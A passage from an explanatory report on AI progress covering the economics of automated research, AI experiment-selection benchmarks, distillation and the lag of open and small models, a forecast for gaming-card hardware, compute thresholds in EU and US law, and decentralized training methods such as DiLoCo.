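where L is labour and E is computing for experiments, both relative to today. The pace would then rise 12.6-fold, because extra thinking can partly replace extra experiments. Economists also use a formula in which it is much harder to replace one with the other. With the same weights, one version is

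1/pace = 0.55/L + 0.45/E.

Under this formula, 100 times the labour raises the pace of research only 2.2-fold, and no amount of labour can raise it further. Much of the dispute over automated research is about which formula is more accurate.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 by studying how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. If an experiment has to be 1% of the size of the final run, a laboratory whose final runs grow fivefold needs five times the computing to do the same number of experiments.

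AI systems that help with research also use chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running those models are not available for experiments, though OpenAI presumably considered the help worth the chips.

Kwa applied Greenblatt's formula to Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers previously spent half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, each became about 2.83 (√8) times as productive. By the formula, research as a whole then becomes only 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55). METR's later figures give a similar factor of about 1.7, since 80% of a 90% speed-up is 72%. The agreement may be partly luck, because Kwa's method counts lines of code, and AI may write more lines for the same function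 or produce code that people would never have bothered to write.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no more people or computing. They estimate that the efficiency of methods tripled each year while research effort also tripled. To keep up that pace, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, because new ideas get harder to find. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For AI alone to supply the extra effort, each one-point gain has to make research about 15% more productive.

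They estimate that each point has recently been worth a gain of about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025. Each point therefore multiplies the gain by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. On these figures, progress would slow down if the number of people and the amount of computing stopped growing.

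Reasonable changes to the inputs can reverse this result or strengthen it. If methods improve tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, while research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the current 9%. But the fourfold gain applies only to people's own work and is probably exaggerated. With Greenblatt's weights, it speeds up research as a whole only 2.1-fold, or 5% per point instead of 9%.

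Automated research could also stall after a quick start. If AI can improve only the methods behind half of a training run's computing, it can at most halve the total. A similar problem arises with methods that work only at large scale. In an extreme example from the paper, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better methods add nothing until the developer gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found such methods because their computing was growing, and might have looked for different ones if it had been fixed.

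### Choosing experiments more efficiently

A laboratory that can't get more computing for experiments can still try to choose better ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting text to train a small language model. The model or expert described each experiment, and a separate AI agent, the same one for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four experts took part, and the human standard for each problem was the best attempt by any expert who tried it.

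The score measures how much less computing a model needs than an expert to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4 scored 0.03. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

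In both formulas for the pace of research, choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as having twice the computing for them. Choosing them 2.3 times as well would therefore raise the ceiling from 2.2-fold to 5.1-fold. If the result carries over to frontier research, a shortage of chips is less of an obstacle.

There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over fully. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs less than 10²⁰ FLOP in 40 hours, under a millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so the test can't measure skill at finding methods that work only at large scale. The problems also came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

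The models are reaching good results sooner, but the quality of their final results has improved at a steady rate, doubling about every 15 months. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this is weak evidence that people are more inventive. The experts did judge results more carefully. The best of them measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

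METR's test of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun used older models and gave a less favourable result. Six models started from an already well-tuned program and could spend up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training faster by about 1% and 1.5% respectively. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. At best, the models were cheaper than people only on budgets up to $3,300, whereas the whole contest has taken about $250,000 of human effort. Newer models would probably do better on the speedrun, since Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 in TasteVal, well below Opus 5.5.

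Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model. Each point on the capabilities index made experimental computing about 15% more productive. If AI directed every experiment and laboratories spent nothing on human researchers, progress would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions about how much smarter AI researchers are worth relative to more copies of them. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that plausible range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Experiments probably take more than that today, so by this calculation laboratories still need growing amounts of computing to keep accelerating.

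## Forecasting when a capability will reach small hardware

The first laboratory to reach a capability runs many failed experiments, but other developers usually reach it later on smaller machines. Better methods let them train a model with less computing and fewer parameters, and faster chips make each FLOP cheaper. Distillation lets them train a small model on the answers of a large one, which saves much of the work of discovery.

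Capabilities reach small hardware more through smaller models than through better chips. Memory usually determines whether a model fits on a small machine, and memory has grown slowly, while the model size needed for a given level of performance has fallen much faster. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored 1,275 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's blind votes between chatbots, according to data collected by Epoch AI. A year later, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 1,286. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed estimates suggest, Gemma 2 matched its score with about one sixty-seventh as many. By July 2025, an Alibaba model with about 30 billion parameters had reached 1,382.

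### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer has a strong model (the teacher) answer a large set of questions, usually with its reasoning written out. The developer discards answers that a checker finds wrong, then trains a smaller model (the student) to predict each token of the remaining text, as in pretraining. The student learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error.

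A developer who owns the teacher can copy more than its text. At each step the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student can learn to match all of them by minimising

−(q₁ ln p₁ + q₂ ln p₂ + …),

where each q is the teacher's probability for a token and each p is the student's. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 6%, the student also learns that Lyon is a more sensible mistake than "banana". Outsiders usually see only the text, and Epoch AI notes that "distillation" is a loose name for training on that alone.

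Distilling a large model into a smaller one can take little compute. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and about 4 billion tokens of its output are enough to distil it. Generating them takes 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on them once takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation could do all this arithmetic in about four days.

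But DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the teacher, nearly 4,000 times as much. The student was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which had already taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain on 18 trillion tokens. Someone who downloads both models can skip this training only because DeepSeek and Alibaba have already done it.

The students' scores also show a limit:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
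|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored only 4.5 points below its teacher on MATH, the easier of the two mathematics tests, but 24 points below on AIME and 22 below on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The MATH score alone would make the student look almost as good as its teacher. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the teacher's whole range of abilities.

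Many small models therefore depend on a large model being trained first, and their low cost doesn't show that the capability was cheap to create. Without new teacher models, distillation would keep spreading existing abilities but would add few new ones. Owners of teacher models can also restrict access to them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times the amount needed for R1.

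### How far behind smaller and open models are

A lag is the time between the first model reaching a score and the first open or small model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had at least the same score as an open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. On Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

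Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The lag is therefore smallest when measured at release. It also shows only how long ago closed models reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337. Nobody yet knows how long open models will take to reach 368, the score of the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2.

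The lag depends on the skill. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its broad capabilities index, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills as of October 2026, and about seven months in judging from photographs how far along someone is in assembling IKEA furniture.

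Government testers found a similar spread in a single model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

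Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) expresses the lag of open models behind closed ones in terms of task length. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

| What trails the best closed models | Lag | Date of data |
|---|---|---|
| Open models at release (Raschka) | 2–6 months | 2024 to December 2026 |
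| Open models, broad index (Epoch AI) | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| Open models, length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Open models, cyber skills (AISI) | 4–7 months | mid-2026 |
| Open models, cyber skills (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Models that fit one gaming card (Epoch AI) | 6–12 months | August 2025 |

Only the last row is about small hardware. The best open models need a rack of chips, so the three-month lag measures how long it takes before people can download a capability, not before most people can run it. Epoch AI based the gaming-card figure on models that fit on an Nvidia RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in December 2024, and a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 less than eight months later.

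More recent evidence suggests a longer lag. On Mozilla's chart from September 2026, the best open model that fits in one server is 10 index points below the top score, and the best on one GPU is 23 points below. Mozilla does not convert these gaps into months. Its "one GPU" may have much more memory than a gaming card. Tom's Hardware mentions an open model, Inkling-Small, that runs on a single B300 but needs at least 180 GB of memory, almost six times what an RTX 5090 has.

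Trends in these lags have been poor predictors. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that day. There was reason for caution in Doubleword's own data, where the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months while the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two.

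The lag could now grow, although AISI's estimate for cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese developers may fall as much as nine months behind because the United States has tightened its rules on renting them chips and American companies have made distillation harder. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe much of their progress to distillation.

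### Whether developers with little computing can keep up

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A better method does not close such a gap if both sides can use it, so in Epoch AI's analysis Ho asks which methods give more help to companies with less to spend.

He doubts that inventing new methods helps small companies catch up. Scarcity may push them towards risky ideas that save computing, but rich companies can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Copying helps followers somewhat. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. But leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models' weights.

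Distillation gives followers more of an advantage, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. There is little evidence on how much it helps. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Ho treats that reduction as an upper limit on what distillation can provide. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though mini does considerably worse on some benchmarks. Ho guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less. Followers still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

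Kimi K2.5 came close to matching GPT-5 with much less computing for training, but almost six months later. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi scored 148 on the capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150. By the time Kimi came out, OpenAI already had a model that scored 154.

### The meek-models argument

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that such gaps will eventually shrink to almost nothing. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training every year, with a frontier developer who starts at the same $1,000 and raises spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). Both train on the same kind of text, and their loss follows a scaling law:

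loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra FLOP. It grows 3.92-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the frontier one. With a dollar buying 10¹⁷ FLOP at the start, the loss above the floor of 1.7 develops as follows:

| Year | Frontier budget | Meek loss above floor | Frontier loss above floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
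| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then closes, because the frontier developer has less and less loss left to remove. In year 20 the frontier budget would be about the size of the world economy, so the scenario in that row can't happen. If the frontier developer's spending stops growing, both sides improve at the same rate and the gap still keeps shrinking.

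The argument is stronger for people who only want to run a model. Thompson and colleagues assume that the cost of running a given model falls ninefold a year. After a tenfold fall, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times as large, and a model that size, trained in the Chinchilla proportions, takes a hundred times as much compute to train. That user catches up much sooner than someone training from scratch.

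The paper's own data are inconclusive. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best had moved closer to the overall leader by 2025. When models were grouped by parameter count instead, the gap appeared constant or growing. The assumption that models learn from one fixed kind of text is also weaker now, because reinforcement learning teaches them skills that no collection of human writing contains.

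A small difference in loss can also matter a lot. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson raised this objection to their own argument in a follow-up with two MIT colleagues, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026). They consider a task that requires T correct tokens in a row. If the loss above the floor is L, the chance of success is roughly e^(−LT). In year 20 of the table, the meek model would finish a 100-token task 29% of the time and the frontier model 98%. The longest task a model could finish half the time is (ln 2)/L tokens, which is 56 for the meek model and about 2,900 for the frontier model.

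That is a 52-fold difference, up from sevenfold in year 10, even though the gap in loss shrank over those ten years. Real tasks tolerate some wrong tokens, so the calculated lengths are far too short, but the ratio still grows when some errors are allowed. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as a score out of 100, but that on a measure without one, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Task length has no maximum and grows much faster than that, so its gap doesn't close.

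The original paper gives the example of two software engineers. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a cheap model eventually serves almost as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and will always gain from the larger model. A larger model can also keep its advantage in competition. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, notes that small differences can have large effects in competitive games, though returns may diminish again as players approach perfect play.

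The meek-models argument is persuasive for fixed tasks, such as translating a letter or answering a known type of exam question. It gives little reason to expect small machines to catch up at work where success depends on completing the longest jobs or outperforming competitors.

### Why apparent parity misleads

Developers can train towards well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to benefit from this. Scores that developers report for their own models deserve the most suspicion. In Mozilla's mostly vendor-run comparisons, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for Sol, a closed model. On professional tasks graded for quality, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, enough to win about 63% of direct comparisons. A customer who saw only the command-line scores would not expect that gap.

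A model that reasons well can still lack knowledge. Small models do badly on obscure factual questions, so an index that leaves out such questions makes these models look closer to the frontier than they are. Tom's Hardware reported that the tests Artificial Analysis added to its index in autumn 2026, including one for invented answers, put Chinese models slightly further behind.

Further gaps appear on long tasks and long documents. AISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. In a test that scattered several facts through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%, according to Mozilla.

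The most striking claims that small models match large ones come from systems that do only one thing. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model in October 2025. It has 7 million parameters, which take up 14 MB at 16 bits each. The model repeatedly passes a draft answer and a set of working numbers through the same two-layer network, updating the numbers several times before each revision of the draft.

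The Tiny Recursive Model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids, and about 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters, scored about 16% and 1%. But R1 is a general language model that was not trained specifically for these puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model was trained on thousands of altered copies of them, including the worked examples that come with each test puzzle. It cannot process language, and it needs separate training for Sudoku or mazes.

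The result is evidence that some reasoning needs very few parameters, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many a general assistant needs. General models have since scored much higher on the same puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 69% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026.

A claim of parity is most credible when an independent tester ran both models with the same software, on private questions, and included long tasks and factual recall. But full parity is not always necessary. A defender has to worry about any model good enough for an attack, even if a better one exists. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, which is six to seven months behind in cyber skills, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

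### A dated forecast for one gaming card

One forecasting question is when an open model running on a single 32 GB gaming card will score 337 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. The model has to reach that score in the compressed form that fits on the card. Claude Fable 5.1 first reached 337 on 1 September 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it in November on far larger hardware than a gaming card.

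At 4 bits per parameter, 32 GB holds at most 64 billion parameters, or about 50 billion with room for working memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, so a model that fits would have to match its score with about 56 times fewer parameters. Gemma 2 matched GPT-4 in a popularity vote after a similar reduction, which took a year, but matching an agent at long tasks is harder.

The basic method adds a lag to the date when a frontier model first reached the score. Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 6 to 12 months gives March to September 2027, but today's indices put more weight on difficult agent work. Open models' lag in cyber skills, a demanding kind of agent work, is about 1.6 times their general lag (6.5 months against 4). Multiplying Epoch AI's figure by this ratio gives 10 to 19 months, or July 2027 to April 2028, with a midpoint in mid-November 2027.

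The factor is a rough estimate taken from one skill, so the range should be wider. A reasonable 80% range is March 2027 to December 2028. The early end assumes the old lag still holds. The late end allows for the 23-point gap on Mozilla's chart and the possibility that developers lose access to good teacher models.

The forecast can be checked against an earlier milestone. Claude Fable 5 reached a score of 323 on 9 June 2026, so the same central lag puts that score on a gaming card around August 2027. If a model running on a gaming card reaches 323 by spring 2027, the later forecast date should be moved earlier too. The forecast covers only running the model, not training it.

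### What compute thresholds in law assume

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

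A fixed threshold works best if the same amount of computing keeps producing about the same capability, but the capability it produces changes over time. GPT-4, trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold and scores 126 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 but is below the threshold, with just over a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. By the 6ND rule, pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so whether it crosses the European threshold depends on how much reinforcement learning followed. According to Anthropic's December disclosure, as reported by ITHome, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts them below California's threshold.

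Thresholds also depend on the assumption that a model's abilities come from its own training compute. The European Act's recitals count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but they don't mention the computing used earlier to train the teacher model. A distilled model can therefore inherit abilities that took far more computing to develop than its own total includes. New York's legislature tried to cover this case in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Distillation at the scale of the R1 example would cost a few thousand dollars, far below that cutoff. Training thresholds also exclude the computing a user spends on longer reasoning after release.

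These weaknesses matter less if the purpose is to detect a capability when it first appears. The first developer to reach it will usually have used a lot of computing, and regulators can measure that before release, when nobody yet knows what the model can do. The lag then gives others time to prepare. For cyber defence, AISI says a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves a short window to fix security flaws before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy brief suggests that governments may later have to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well.

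The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and can change the threshold. But lowering it to follow a fixed capability would soon make it cover weak models too. If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP of training at the end of 2023 takes 3.7 × 10²³ at the end of 2026. A threshold set there would cover Llama-3 8B, a model from 2024 that runs on a laptop.

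## Checking whether the work can be spread over the internet

In December 2025 the largest data centre had about 300,000 H100 equivalents, less than 2% of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Because so much computing lies elsewhere, some have argued that a machine mind would need a worldwide network, while others argue only that such a network could replace a large site. There is good evidence that a network isn't necessary. Whether one could replace a large site depends on whether the machines are training a model, sharing one running copy or each running their own copy.

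### A mind made of the whole internet

The idea that a network could become a mind is older than the internet. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Dial F for Frankenstein*, a short story from the 1960s, satellites link the world's telephone exchanges, and the combined network becomes conscious. In later versions of the idea, intelligence emerges once enough computers are connected.

The development of AI since then doesn't support this idea. A model gets its abilities from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a measured error. The internet carries data between machines, but no algorithm adjusts its links to make the whole network better at predicting or planning. Connecting more computers doesn't change that. Folding@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak, which Epoch AI notes was more than the 500 fastest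 supercomputers of the time combined. It produced protein simulations because that was what its software was written to do.

Capable models also run without a wide network. Bonsai 27B runs on a phone with no internet connection, and Kimi K3 needs a rack of chips in one room. The internet mainly contributed the text these models were trained on.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually train on many chips through data parallelism, in which each group of chips gets a copy of the model and a different part of each batch of text. Each group computes its own corrections to the parameters. The groups then average their corrections and apply the same change to every copy before the next step begins.

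For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one set of corrections takes up 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits. The time to send it depends on the link:

| Link speed | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second (data centre) | 2.8 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second (home) | 3.1 hours |

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that a common way of averaging the corrections sends about twice this much data over each participant's link. A data centre can avoid most of the delay by sending the corrections for some layers while it is still calculating others. Over a home connection, the chips would be idle almost all the time. In an extreme case calculated by Epoch AI, training a 671-billion-parameter model over links of 60 megabits per second with 32-bit corrections would take 8 days per update and about 5,000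 years in total.

Splitting a single copy of a model across several chips requires even faster links. Developers can divide the arithmetic inside each layer, but then the chips have to exchange results in every layer. Giving each chip a few whole layers requires less communication. Developers keep the heaviest traffic inside a server, where links carry hundreds of gigabytes per second.

In ordinary training, the chips also work in lockstep, so one failed chip can stop all the others. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A company can replace a failed chip and restart from a saved copy, but that doesn't work with volunteers, whose machines may disconnect every few minutes.

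### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to exchange updates much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for many steps before it shares anything. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
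3. Site i works out how far its parameters have moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second algorithm uses the average to update the shared parameters, adding some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site copies the result and starts again.

With 500 local steps between exchanges, each 3.1-hour exchange adds an average of about 22 seconds per step. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 reduces that to 5.6 seconds.

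*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compresses the updates much further. From every 4,096 changes, a site sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It adds most of what it left out to the next round's changes, so little is lost permanently. The compressed update averages 0.22 bits per parameter, which reduces the 140 GB update to 1.9 GB. Sending that takes about two and a half minutes at 100 megabits per second, or 0.3 seconds per step if the sites still take 500 steps per round.

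The copies diverge while they train separately, so DiLoCo does not give exactly the same result as ordinary training. In the 2023 experiments, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters to a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation and data reached a slightly worse 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

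Those models were tiny, so the next step was to test larger ones. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, sharing updates every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training, where a minus sign means that DiLoCo did better:

| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
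|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Splitting training across sites hurts larger models less. But with four sites the penalty stopped shrinking at 2.4 billion parameters, so it may not disappear at frontier scale. Small differences in loss can also take a lot of compute to make up. From these results, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, a long extrapolation from eight, training would take about six times as much compute as on a single cluster.

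DiLoCo as first designed still sends all its data at once, while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that sends one part of the model at a time, at 4 bits per parameter, and continues training during the exchange. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, it needed links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Larger models don't necessarily need faster links, because the computing in each step grows faster than the data sent.

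*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2026) describes a training method in which sites don't have to wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. A site that fails can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, chips split into eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work. The figure for ordinary training was 58%, even when it could drop failed chips and continue. Test scores were about the same for both methods, although the largest real model in these comparisons had only 9 billion parameters.

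Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods over the same distances. Links that fast are realistic between data centres, but they are 20 to 50 times faster than the home connection in the example.

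### The largest runs over the internet

Several small companies have used these methods to train models on machines that belong to different owners. The compute figures below come from the 6ND rule:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
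| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups, which computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8 minutes exchanging updates. The model performed poorly in tests by Lidin and colleagues, answering 32.7% of MMLU questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. Consilience 40B scored 24.2% on the same test.

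Covenant-72B was a large improvement, scoring 67.1%. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that took nearly twice as much computing, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. So the best of these internet-trained models was about level with an ordinary open model almost three years older.

Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join the Covenant run. A checking program tested contributors' updates on small samples of text and rejected those that didn't help. The hardware requirement was high because in DiLoCo every site needs its own full copy of the model. At full precision, the parameters and the running averages that guide their updates take up about 12 bytes per parameter, or 864 GB for this model. About 17 contributors took part at a time, using small clusters of data-centre chips and not home computers.

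Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took only 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing. Each contributor has to download everyone else's update, which at 2 GB each comes to nearly 40 GB with 20 contributors. At their stated link-speed limit of 500 megabits per second, that would take ten minutes rather than 70 seconds, so the real links were probably faster. The download grows with the number of contributors, and with 1,000 it would be about 2 terabytes per round unless some of the machines combined the updates first.

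Pluralis-8B is closer to the popular picture of home computers working together. Pluralis Research split the model's layers into seven stages, and each machine held only one stage, so consumer graphics cards had enough memory. Software passed each batch of text from stage to stage, compressing the data about a hundredfold. Machines holding the same stage averaged a small fraction of their parameters in the background. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. Avraham and colleagues report that the loss stayed close to that of a centralised run and the network was 63% as efficient as a group of H100s.

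The run was still very small. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, which takes 6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × 170,000, or 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Twenty-two H100s at 40% utilisation could supply that much compute, so three eight-chip servers could have replaced the whole network.

Another company, 0G Labs (2026), claims to have trained an earlier and larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025 over links of 1 gigabit per second. It said it was retraining the model in public. A parameter count doesn't show how much training a model received, so it doesn't establish which run used the most computing.

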